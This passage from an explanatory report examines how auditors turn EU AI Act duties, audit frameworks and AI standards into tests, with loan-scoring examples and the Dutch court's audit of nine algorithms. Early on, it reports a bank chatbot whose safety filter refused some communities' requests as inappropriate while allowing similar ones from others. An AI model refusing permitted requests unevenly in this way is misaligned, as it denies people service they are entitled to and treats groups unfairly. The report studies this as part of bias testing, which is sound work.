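The hardest duties to convert contain open terms such as "appropriate" levels of robustness or "possible biases". An auditor can replace such a term with a measurement. To measure bias in a chatbot, for example, Paul and Nandy send it the same request several times, changing only a demographic detail about the person asking, and test whether the answers differ on eight measures. The auditor can also replace the term with a procedure, checking that the provider set a level, gave reasons for it and met it, or rely on expert judgment. In *MARLA*, Buscemi and colleagues expect much of the assessment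 under the Act to rely on expert judgment, because experts have not agreed on thresholds for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability.

Each replacement can miss part of what the law protects. The same researchers tested a customer-service chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg for bias. They began with seven demographic categories and expanded them to eleven after workshops with the bank. Customer-service staff helped write more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German. Thousands of runs produced no openly discriminatory answer. But the chatbot's safety filter refused some communities' requests as inappropriate while allowing requests with much the same meaning from others. The bank would have passed under the criterion "the chatbot gives no discriminatory answers". The researchers found the problem partly by luck, since nobody had designed the test set-up to look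 for uneven refusals.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that someone has to make before an auditor can judge whether a system meets this requirement: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Each choice is partly technical and partly a judgment about which errors are worse.

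Suppose the lender wants its model to replace its loan officers in predicting who will default. It takes 1,000 past loans, 100 of which ended in default, and has the model and the officers each assess the original applications without knowing the outcomes. The table shows the confusion matrix for each (the counts of correct and incorrect predictions by type), with two common metrics below.

| | Model | Loan officers |
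|---|---|---|
| Defaulters correctly flagged | 40 | 70 |
| Defaulters missed | 60 | 30 |
| Good borrowers wrongly flagged | 20 | 100 |
| Good borrowers correctly cleared | 880 | 800 |
| Accuracy (correct predictions out of all 1,000) | 92% | 87% |
| Recall (defaulters flagged out of all 100) | 40% | 70% |

If the model must do at least as well as the officers it replaces, it passes on accuracy but fails on recall. Both metrics are defensible for a law meant to protect people. The officers would wrongly turn away 100 good borrowers, five times as many as the model. But the model would lend to 60 people who cannot repay, twice as many as the officers, and such debt can do lasting harm.

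According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission says that "accuracy" in the Act means a system's capability to perform its task, and warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy. The provider therefore cannot settle the matter by pointing to the word. Statistical accuracy can also mislead when one outcome is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate, and note that a system that never detected melanoma could score about as well in the general population. In the loan example, a model that cleared everybody would be 90 per cent accurate, which is higher than the officers' score.

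The verdict depends on how much worse it is to miss a defaulter than to turn away a good borrower, which the auditor cannot determine by testing. If a missed defaulter counts *w* times as much, the model's errors add up to 60*w* + 20 and the officers' to 30*w* + 100. The model therefore does less harm than the officers if *w* is below 80/30, or about 2.7, and more if it is above.

Combining the metrics into one score still involves this choice but makes it harder to see. The officers score slightly higher, 0.52 to 0.50, on F1, a common average of recall and precision (the share of flagged borrowers who default). A reader who saw only those figures would think the two nearly interchangeable, although they make opposite kinds of error.

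All 1,000 cases are loans that the lender granted, so the test contains none of the applicants it rejected, even though the model will also be used on people like them. Results for small groups are also unreliable. If ten of the defaulters belong to one ethnic minority and the model flags four of them, its true recall for that minority could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent.

The threshold is also a choice. The lender could compare the model with its average officer or its best one. It might accept a weaker model if officers still made every decision and used the model's score only to sort their files. Similarly, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a skin cancer tool that replaces a dermatologist has to meet a higher standard than one that helps a family doctor.

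The auditor therefore needs the four counts, overall and for each relevant group, with a margin of error. She also needs to know how the lender selected the test loans, which errors it considered worse and by how much, and why it chose its threshold. The lender should prove that it made these decisions before it saw the results, because otherwise it could pick the metric that its model passes. The Act requires providers to document and justify their metrics and to state the expected accuracy overall and for the groups on whom they intend to use the system. But it does not expressly require them to report each metric separately or explain how they weighed one kind of error against another.

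If the lender can show that it set *w* at 2 in advance, for stated reasons, the auditor can report that the lender chose a level, justified it and met it. If the lender has no such record, she should report that it has not shown its accuracy to be appropriate, even at 92 per cent. She has not established in either case that 2 is the right number, and a court could later disagree with it.

### Software that does the translating

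This work is slow and expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system for an assessment under the AI Act. Developers have responded with tools that automate parts of the work. The tools differ in how much evidence they examine.

The simplest tools rely on what the user types in. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 free tools, one of them run by the European Commission. They ran six invented cases, from emotion recognition at work (which the Act prohibits) to an email spam filter, through the eight tools that use questionnaires, and collected 48 reports. Ten of the 12 tools covered prohibited practices, and ten covered whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set duties on risk management, data, logs, oversight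 and accuracy. A lender could therefore use most of the tools to find out whether its model is high-risk, but not whether it meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

The researchers also scored the language of the reports. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Of 220 sentences with a word such as "must" or "should", 168 gave the user no practical instruction, though most of those stated a legal duty. These scores measure how definite and practical a report sounds, not whether it is right, and the researchers did not set out to establish the correct legal answer for every case. The TÜV Risk Navigator hedged least of the eight, yet it classified any system with real-time biometric identification as prohibited, when the ban concerns police use in public places. Some hedging is appropriate, because the tools have very little information about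 the system. None of the 12 checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

Other tools work from a system's documentation. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tests TERE4AI, which uses language models to split the Act into single obligations and rewrite them for a particular system. One paragraph of Article 10 yielded ten obligations, permissions and similar provisions. TERE4AI generated 250 requirements from the public files of a CV-ranking tool and a medical imaging tool. Five AI ethics experts rated 37 of them, and the majority judged nearly all correct, complete, clear and specific to the system.

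The experts compared each requirement with the wording of the Act that it cited, so the result supports only the step from provision to criterion. The researchers make no claim about legal compliance. The tailoring also used little information about the systems, since TERE4AI could not determine 38 of the 44 facts it looks for in one system and 39 in the other. Three experts considered the imaging tool high-risk, one considered it prohibited, and one could not tell.

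Language models can also try to judge compliance themselves. When Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same 120 excerpts that their legal experts had rated, the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven. Another, OpenAI's o3 mini, rated more than half of the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did and under 2 per cent as less compliant, which is a dangerous bias in an auditor. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect score would show only that a model agreed with the median of three human ratings of fictional documents.

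*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the travel technology company Amadeus that tries to identify specific gaps in a company's compliance. It uses a list of 20 types of gap in accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, such as measuring accuracy without setting a minimum. Fixed rules search the company's answers to a compliance questionnaire for signs of each gap, and a language model handles the ambiguous answers. The researchers tested the system on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps.

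The Amadeus system scored 0.831 on F1, an average of the share of real gaps it found and the share of its reported gaps that were real. The best alternative, OpenAI's GPT-4o given a few worked examples, scored 0.533. The published rates imply that the Amadeus system found 32 of the 37 gaps and raised eight false alarms, while GPT-4o found 24 and raised 29. With so few cases, a few different answers would change these scores noticeably.

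The results varied with the kind of duty. The system made no mistakes on how long companies keep logs, where it only had to compare a stated period with the six-month minimum. It did much worse, scoring 0.68, on whether the people overseeing a machine learning system know enough to do so. Both scores measure agreement with two experts about what a company wrote. If a lender claimed to keep its logs for a year but deleted them after a month, the system would report no gap, and that answer would be scored as correct against the experts' labels.

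Paul and Nandy's software comes closest to examining the AI system itself. It runs 43 pass-or-fail checks before each release and during use, and stores the results by article of the Act. On two company systems, it reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit, including three violations that could lead to penalties, with about 75 per cent less labour. The comparison covers two systems and one set of auditors, and it cannot reveal problems that both the software and the auditors missed.

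To check whether robustness is "appropriate", the software derives a threshold from the provider's documented performance and a minimum based on the state of the art, and records the reasons alongside the result. The provider still influences the threshold, but an auditor can see and challenge it.

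## How do audit frameworks combine many laws and standards into one review?

The lender's scoring model must comply with several laws and standards. The AI Act covers its accuracy and human oversight, data protection law covers the applicants' personal data, equality law covers discrimination, and information security standards cover who may change the code. Four separate audits would each request many of the same documents, so an audit framework combines the requirements into one list of questions. Ideally, each question is listed with its source, the risk it addresses, and the evidence needed to answer it.

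The best-documented list of this kind belongs to the Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent body that checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. The court developed it because complex algorithms needed closer scrutiny than ministers were giving them (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). The table shows four of the list's questions from *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), which the court published under its Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer. The last column gives only examples, because the court asks each organisation to explain and document how it has limited each risk.

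| Source | Risk | Question | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The agency skips an impact assessment that the law requires | Has the agency carried out the assessment, if it had to? | The assessment, dated before launch |
| Dutch constitution, European Convention on Human Rights | The algorithm discriminates | Do the data and the model lead to discrimination? | Results compared between groups |
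| ISO/IEC 27002 and the Dutch government's security baseline | Somebody gains access to the algorithm without permission | Do access rights change when an employee leaves or changes jobs? | A list of leavers checked against open accounts |
| European Commission's AI ethics guidelines | One-sided advice leads to mistakes | Did users and other stakeholders take part in the development? | Minutes of design meetings |

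The questions fall under governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management. The court covers a fifth perspective, ethics, by linking many of these questions to an ethical principle, such as fairness or human autonomy, rather than by adding separate ones. Before using the list, the auditor answers seven general questions, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data and whether it learns, to determine which of the other questions are relevant. For example, a fixed decision tree has no training settings, so the auditor can skip the question about how the developers chose them.

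A merged list combines requirements with different legal force. An agency breaks the law if it skips a legally required impact assessment, but it may not if it designs an algorithm without consulting its users. The auditor rates both controls on the same scale, so a reader who sees only the overall verdict cannot tell whether the agency acted illegally. The auditor therefore needs to report the source of the requirement behind each finding.

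### Frameworks for public auditors

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint white paper on machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the German office (Bundesrechnungshof), describes it as the first internationally agreed text of its kind. The white paper drew on the offices' audits of ordinary software projects, their pilot audits of AI, and academic research. It lists risks and suggests audit steps, and comes with a tool that generates a questionnaire for a particular audit. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article that introduced the white paper to other public auditors, points out that a model usually sits inside a larger IT system, which the auditor also has to examine.

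The five offices had few systems to try it on. The UK's National Audit Office wrote in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not coming across many machine learning models in government decisions. By March 2026, *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices, described public authorities moving from pilots to full-scale use.

The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* presents a newer catalogue produced by the same five offices and Brazil's. It covers a system's life cycle, from governance and data to model development, evaluation before launch, change control and live operation. For each stage, it lists the AI risks that a public body should manage and the controls that an auditor will expect to find. The offices offer it to the bodies they audit as well as to auditors, so that an agency can prepare its evidence while building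 the system.

In 2021, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a framework with four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each part, the framework lists good practices, questions about them and procedures for checking the answers. Like the white paper, it leaves the auditor to decide how serious a gap is.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

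In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied its framework to nine algorithms. It started from an inventory it had made the year before and added cases from the national ombudsman, the press and other sources. It picked algorithms that strongly affected people or businesses and that it thought were most likely to be used improperly. It also wanted a range of policy fields and techniques, and it excluded pilots and algorithms that agencies had already switched off.

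That last rule excluded the best-known failure, a risk model that the Dutch benefits department used to select applications for manual checks. The department stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not meet GDPR requirements. The data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Met the framework |
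| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Data exchange | Met the framework |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Data exchange | Met the framework |
| Enterprise agency | Assesses applications for Covid support | Risk model | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses housing benefit claims | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
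| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension claims | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Search function | Failed on several counts |
| Identity data office | Assesses the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed on several counts |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Learning algorithm | Failed on several counts |

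At least two auditors assessed each algorithm before the whole team discussed it. They rated every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using documents, interviews and observations during the interviews. They sent their ratings to the organisation for comment and revised them in light of its reply. They then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant high risk by default, but the auditors could lower the rating if the context or another safeguard justified it. An algorithm failed if the risk stayed high on any of the main elements. The court's summary chart shows twelve of these, including monitoring, bias in the data and access management.

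The most common failure was in access control, which has little to do with machine learning. Six organisations could not tell whether only the right employees had access to the algorithm and its data, or could change the algorithm. The court had reported such weaknesses in government IT for years. An audit limited to the model's predictions would have missed them, even though anyone able to edit a pension algorithm's code can change its decisions.

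Outsourcing caused a different problem at the identity data office. Its contract with the supplier of the passport photo software had no clear terms about the algorithm, so the office could not check whether the algorithm still worked as intended. The office did not know which photo characteristics the software used, so it could not rule out that the software rejected people of some nationalities more often than others.

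The police had never checked their forecasting system for bias, though it learns from historical crime data. If officers once patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will have recorded more crime there, and the system's forecasts may direct patrols back to the same places. The police had also collected nationality data that the system did not use in its calculations. Neither the police nor the identity data office had carried out a data protection impact assessment.

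These findings are about missing controls. The court did not test for bias itself, so it concluded only that it could not rule out bias, and the photo software may treat everyone alike. Likewise, the three passes show only that the organisations had taken measures against the main risks, not how often the algorithms made mistakes.

Three of the seven technically simple algorithms passed, and both complex ones failed. This is weak evidence that complexity is to blame, because there were only nine cases and most of the simple algorithms failed too. The Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit) had looked for risky cases and warned against generalising from them, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are unsound. When members of parliament later asked what share of government algorithms would fail, the court said it could not estimate this because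 nobody had a central overview of the algorithms in use.

### What happened afterwards

The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' information and data protection officers whether the six failed algorithms could responsibly stay in use. They answered that existing measures controlled the risks well enough for the time being. Because the officers worked for the ministries concerned, their answer was closer to an internal audit than to a second independent opinion.

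Several organisations disputed the findings. The court replied that its criteria came from existing laws, guidelines and standards. The questions on IT controls, for example, came from ISO/IEC 27002 and the government's security baseline. This is a good answer to an agency that considers a criterion arbitrary, but it would be stronger if every question named its source. Many of the privacy questions refer to the GDPR, while those on governance cite no specific law or standard.

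The identity data office broadly accepted the findings on its controls. It replied that it had already fixed the problem of supervising its supplier, that the supplier would no longer change the algorithm without its knowledge, and that nobody had complained about the software (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). The lack of complaints is weak evidence of fairness, because applicants whose photos are rejected cannot see whether this happens more often to people who look like them. The Algemene Rekenkamer called the replies of the police and the migration directorate worrying and urged the responsible minister to step in.

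The Netherlands Court of Audit has audited algorithms every year since 2022. If an algorithm fails, the court now also decides whether to record a formal shortcoming against the minister. In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, two of its staff, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, report that the audits have led organisations to give privacy a higher priority and greatly improve their documentation. This is the auditors' own view of their influence, and they give no figures to support it.

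A wider survey suggests that progress was uneven. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Algemene Rekenkamer asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems and counted 433 that they were using or had tried, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of these systems and had entered only 5 per cent in the public register of algorithms.

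In its 2025 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined the police again, this time looking at a system called iTrechter. It published the results in May 2026. Members of parliament then asked for the number of iTrechter profiles for which the police had failed to justify their use of personal data. They also asked whether the police had explained why they could not let the auditors inspect the system's security.

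### Turning many answers into one verdict

Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combines the answers to its audit questions differently from the Dutch court. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* merges the white paper and the Dutch framework into a single set of questions, which the office used on four public-sector AI systems. The office rates each answer low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1), then averages the ratings under each principle, such as privacy or equal treatment, and expresses the result as a percentage.

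Six questions cover equal treatment. Suppose a system rates high on five of them but low on the one about whether the data and the model cause discrimination. It scores 5/6, or 83 per cent. A system that doesn't discriminate but lacks the supplier's documentation about its data gets the same score. Under the Dutch rule, the first system would fail if its remaining risk of bias were high, however good its paperwork was.

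A drawback of the Dutch rule is that it gives the Social Insurance Bank, whose problems were mainly with IT controls, the same verdict as the police. The auditors' freedom to lower a risk rating also matters more when one rating can decide the outcome. The Dutch approach still seems better than Norway's for an audit against law, since an organisation cannot make up for breaking one law by obeying five others. Norway's percentages are more useful for tracking whether an agency is improving. Riksrevisjonen calls them "activity levels" and notes that a low or medium rating may be enough for some systems.

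Auditors who merge sources can also count one failing twice. Data protection law has its own principles of fairness and transparency, which overlap with the framework's separate questions on both. Riksrevisjonen therefore tests fairness and transparency less strictly under privacy than under the separate questions.

The Norwegian office prefers to test fairness by comparing error rates between groups, for example how many women and how many men a system wrongly selects for inspection. It does not accept that a system is fair because its data contain no protected characteristics, since other variables can stand in for them. Six of the nine Dutch organisations could show that they used neither nationality nor obvious substitutes for it. By the Norwegian standard, this would not have shown that their algorithms treated people equally.

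### Catalogues for assessors

Other frameworks are for private assessors or companies checking themselves. The AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer et al., 2026) describes how the assessor first profiles the system and its intended use, then analyses how much protection people need in each dimension. For each dimension, the assessor sets objectives for reducing risk, chooses criteria that show whether the system meets them, and records the measures taken. The assessor then makes an overall judgment.

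Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wrote a narrower catalogue, AIC4, for cloud-based AI services. It builds on the office's general catalogue for cloud security and adds criteria such as robustness, data quality and bias. Auditors report on a service's compliance with AIC4 under ISAE 3000, so customers receive an established type of report.

ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, takes its criteria more directly from legislation. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) sets out certification schemes based on texts such as the GDPR, the AI Act and New York City's hiring law. Each criterion has two possible results, compliant or non-compliant. ForHumanity often requires a company to hold several certificates within the same twelve months instead of merging all the laws into one scheme. For example, a lender seeking AI Act certification would also need GDPR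 certification. Under ForHumanity's scheme for UK data protection law, a supplier that provides part of the system also needs a certificate. Under such a rule, the Dutch identity data office could not have obtained a certificate while its supplier's software remained a black box.

The company and the certifier define in a contract exactly what the audit covers. They list the data going in and out, the AI component, the legal basis for using the data, and which neighbouring systems they leave out and why. The definition must not mislead the people whose data the system uses.

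To make its criteria work in several countries, ForHumanity often refers to "Relevant Legal Frameworks" instead of naming laws, and the audited company has to work out which laws apply. Such a criterion has a yes-or-no answer, but the auditor still needs legal judgment to tell whether the company's list is complete. Local law also limits what the criteria cover. ForHumanity supports gender equality, yet it would omit the principle from a scheme for a country that does not accept it, so a certificate issued there would not show whether a system discriminates against women.

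*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) adapts a procedure from IT auditing instead of adding another catalogue. The auditor maps the system onto a model of its life cycle, from specification to deployment, and assigns questions from the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI to each stage. She uses this mapping to decide which documents to request and which roles to interview. Benbouzid and colleagues piloted the procedure on real systems at two organisations in their research consortium.

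| Framework | Source of criteria | Object audited | Evidence | Form of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper and newer catalogue | Audit practice and research | Machine learning in public bodies | Questionnaire answers, proof of controls | Each audit office decides |
| US Government Accountability Office | Federal control standards and expert advice | AI systems, mainly in federal agencies | Documents, interviews, test results | Findings, no fixed score |
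| Algemene Rekenkamer | Laws, security standards, ethics guidelines | Any algorithm in use, and its management | Documents, interviews, observation | Meets the framework or does not |
| Riksrevisjonen | White paper and Dutch framework | AI systems in public bodies | Answers to audit questions, documents | Percentage for each principle |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Six dimensions of trustworthy AI | One AI application | Documents, technical and operational data | Reasoned judgment |
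| AIC4 | A public agency's own criteria | AI cloud service | Proof of the provider's controls | Assurance report |
| ForHumanity | Laws of the country concerned | System defined by contract | Documents for each criterion | Certificate |
| Benbouzid and colleagues | European Commission checklist | Machine learning system, stage by stage | Documents, direct tests | Report with terms for the next audit |

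### Certifying an emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested the Fraunhofer catalogue on software that guesses emotions from faces, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. The software came from RIOT, an art installation in which a film's story changes according to the viewer's expression.

In an earlier trial, the researchers found that the system failed several requirements. They could not fix it because its developers no longer maintained the software, so they built a close copy to start from. The copy had the same main weakness as the original. Its training and test data included too little information on race, age and other characteristics to show whether it worked equally well for everyone. The researchers adapted the datasets, tested the model again and found further problems that a review of documents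 could have missed, including uncertain predictions and inconsistent performance.

The researchers improved the model and repeated the assessment. The new version was more accurate and more reliable, performed fairly across demographic groups by their chosen measures, and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They concluded that the catalogue is most useful during development, when developers can still improve a model that fails a criterion.

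The study's results from before the improvements are more persuasive evidence that the catalogue can catch faults than the later results, because the same team built, corrected and passed the model. For the fairness work, the team labelled the training faces with an adapted version of the FairFace software, so the fairness results depend partly on the accuracy of those labels.

Autischer and colleagues do not claim that the improved system complies with the AI Act. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before legislators finished the Act, and a catalogue written outside the formal standards process gives no presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards could give that presumption, but they were incomplete when Autischer and colleagues wrote. EN 18286, a quality management standard, contains no test of whether a face-reading model is fair. Forster and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the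 emotion study, add that using the catalogue does not lead to an EU declaration of conformity, which the provider of a high-risk system must sign.

The assessment also covered only two of the six dimensions. The researchers had rated both as medium risk, but they skipped others with the same rating because they ran out of time.

### Missing documents and limited time

Combined frameworks often take a long time to apply, because much of the evidence has to be written before anyone can audit it. Forster and colleagues describe the Fraunhofer process as heavy on documentation. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen found one Dutch organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than fifty data protection impact assessments. They also noticed that a gap in governance tends to come with gaps in other areas. For example, an agency that doesn't monitor its algorithm usually has no evidence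 that it has reduced the model's risks either.

Benbouzid and colleagues note that developers have no standard way of documenting machine learning systems. An auditor with access to the system can check what the developer discloses, and can design extra tests if the developer's tests seem badly chosen. Audits with different extra tests are harder to compare, so the auditor should report the results of those tests separately.

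An auditor who cannot cover the whole framework should choose what to leave out based on risk, before seeing any results, and list the omissions next to the verdict. Otherwise, a lender audited only on reliability and fairness could advertise that it passed a six-dimension audit.

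## What do published AI standards require, and what do they leave open?

The Netherlands Court of Audit could defend its questions on access control by citing a security standard. Standards bodies now also publish standards specifically for AI, but these mostly give instructions for choosing the figures that the law leaves out, such as how far a loan model's error rates may differ between groups.

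AI standards govern organisations, risk processes, data and models, or methods of testing. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for organisations, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition. EN 18286, the European quality management standard, also governs organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft prEN 18228, describes a process for managing the risks of AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the final draft of specification TS 12791, deals with bias in data and models. It relies on a general software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, for documenting tests.

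| What it governs | Example | One requirement | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | ISO/IEC 42001 | Conduct internal audits at planned intervals | How long the intervals are |
| Risk processes | prEN 18228 | Establish objective criteria for acceptable risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| Data and models | TS 12791 | Use representative data to test performance | How to measure representativeness |
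| Test methods | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, as TS 12791 applies it | Describe the tests in a test plan | What score counts as a pass |

In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and an auditor can record a nonconformity only against a "shall". Under TS 12791, for example, a company that sells training data shall tell the buyer where the data came from, unless the law prevents it. It should also say where workers labelled the data, but it can withhold this and still conform.

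### Inside ISO/IEC 42001

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 require every certified organisation to follow a management cycle. The organisation sets a scope and an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, plans for risks, provides staff and resources, runs its controls, checks how well they work, and corrects what went wrong. ISO's standards for quality and security management have the same clause structure, so a company can run them together with ISO/IEC 42001.

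Most of the differences between certified organisations arise in the planning clause. A lender would work through it as follows:

1. It writes criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks.
2. It identifies risks, estimates their consequences and likelihood, and compares them with the criteria.
3. It chooses controls for the risks it wants to reduce, and checks its choice against a reference list in Annex A in case it has forgotten one.
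4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
5. Its managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the lender to assess consequences for individuals and society as well as for itself, and to use a separate impact assessment in its risk assessment. The standard is therefore less one-sided than the European Commission suggested when it objected that it is about risk to the organisation. But the lender looks for risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and its own managers decide which to accept, so it could study the harm to rejected applicants carefully and then accept it.

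Annex A contains 38 controls in nine areas, from AI policy to relations with suppliers and customers. Of these, 25 require the organisation to document something, and none contains a numerical value. Under the control on event logs, for example, the lender decides at which stages to keep logs, but must keep them at least while the system is in use. The control sets no retention period, whereas the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

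The organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It can exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, or if it is not externally required, and it can add controls of its own. *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, likewise tells companies to choose controls based on their own risks. Annex B offers advice on carrying out each control, but an organisation does not have to justify ignoring it.

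### What a certificate covers

Each organisation also decides what its management system covers. If a bank includes only one department, "the organisation" in the standard means that department, and "top management" means the people who run it. Two banks could therefore hold the same certificate for management systems that cover quite different parts of their business.

| | First lender | Second lender |
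|---|---|---|
| Scope | The loan-scoring model | The customer-service chatbot, but not the loan-scoring model |
| Five controls on data | Adopts all five, because it trains the model itself | Adopts only the one on data quality, because a supplier trains the chatbot |
| Control on suppliers | Excludes it, because it builds and runs the model itself | Adopts it |
| Acceptable risk | Error rates for two groups differ by at most two points | At most one answer in 100 is wrong |

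A rejected applicant who saw the second lender's certificate might wrongly assume that somebody had examined the model that rejected her. These differences in controls are legitimate, since a company that buys a chatbot has little use for a control on preparing training data.

Differences in the last row can affect two lenders with identical models. If one tolerates a ten-point gap between groups and the other does not, the first has fewer unacceptable risks to treat, so it needs fewer controls. The auditor can reject a lender's decision to leave out a control if it contradicts the lender's own risk assessment, for instance if the lender rated biased data as a serious risk but left out the control on data quality. She has much less basis for rejecting the lender's tolerance of a ten-point gap. A legal limit on the gap would bind the lender, because its AI policy must include a commitment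 to meet applicable requirements, but often no such limit exists.

Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs the scope, the statement of applicability and the risk criteria. The lender must have all three in some form, but it doesn't have to publish them. It only has to make its list of controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates.

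### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a looser alternative, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (*AI RMF 1.0*), published in January 2023 for voluntary use. Its summary describes it as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", meaning that a hospital and a lender can both use it. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and risks, "measure" covers the analysis of those risks, and "manage" covers the response to them.

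The NIST framework divides each function into outcomes. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. The framework does not prescribe a metric or a tolerable level of risk. NIST adds detail through profiles for particular uses. It published one for generative AI in 2024, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure.

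NIST does not certify that companies follow its AI Risk Management Framework, so when a lender advertises that it does, the lender may be the only party that has checked. A customer could write the framework into a contract and send an auditor, but the customer, lender and auditor would first have to agree on what evidence would be enough for each outcome in the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves less to negotiate because its clauses specify which records a company must keep.

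The content of the framework also depends on which government is in power. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to it. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST uses for its work in this field on its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised September 2026). The draft's emblem still shows the four functions. A contract that refers to "the NIST framework" should now name the version.

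### Measuring bias without a limit

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), known as TR 24027, is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements. It therefore imposes no numerical limit on bias, even though bias can be measured statistically. It defines bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. Every classifier is biased in this sense, because its purpose is to treat cases differently, as when a loan model separates applicants who are likely to repay from those who are not.

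ISO/IEC (2021) does not define fairness because the concept depends too much on social and ethical context. According to the report, the same difference in how people are treated can be harmful in one use and necessary in another. Judging people by age may be unacceptable in hiring, but age can matter a great deal in choosing a medical treatment. The report describes several fairness metrics and leaves the choice to the reader.

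Suppose the lender knew which applicants would repay, and its model gave these results for two groups of 1,000:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among those who would repay | 720 of 800 | 516 of 600 | |
| Approved, among those who would default | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 | |
| Demographic parity: approval rate for all applicants | 76% | 59.6% | 16.4 points |
| Equality of opportunity: approval rate for those who would repay | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
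| Predictive equality: approval rate for those who would default | 20% | 20% | None |

Each metric is satisfied when the two percentages in its row are equal. Equalized odds, another metric in the report, requires both equality of opportunity and predictive equality. If the lender tolerates gaps of up to five percentage points, its model fails only demographic parity. If it tolerates gaps of only up to three, the model also fails equality of opportunity, and therefore equalized odds.

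Improving the model would not solve the problem with demographic parity. Let *r* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the approval rate among those people, and *f* the approval rate among those who would default. The group's overall approval rate is *tr* + *f*(1 − *r*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, as equalized odds requires, the groups' approval rates differ by (*t* − *f*) multiplied by the difference in *r*. If *t* is 90 per cent and *f* is 20 per cent for both groups, and *r* differs by 20 percentage points, the gap is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points.

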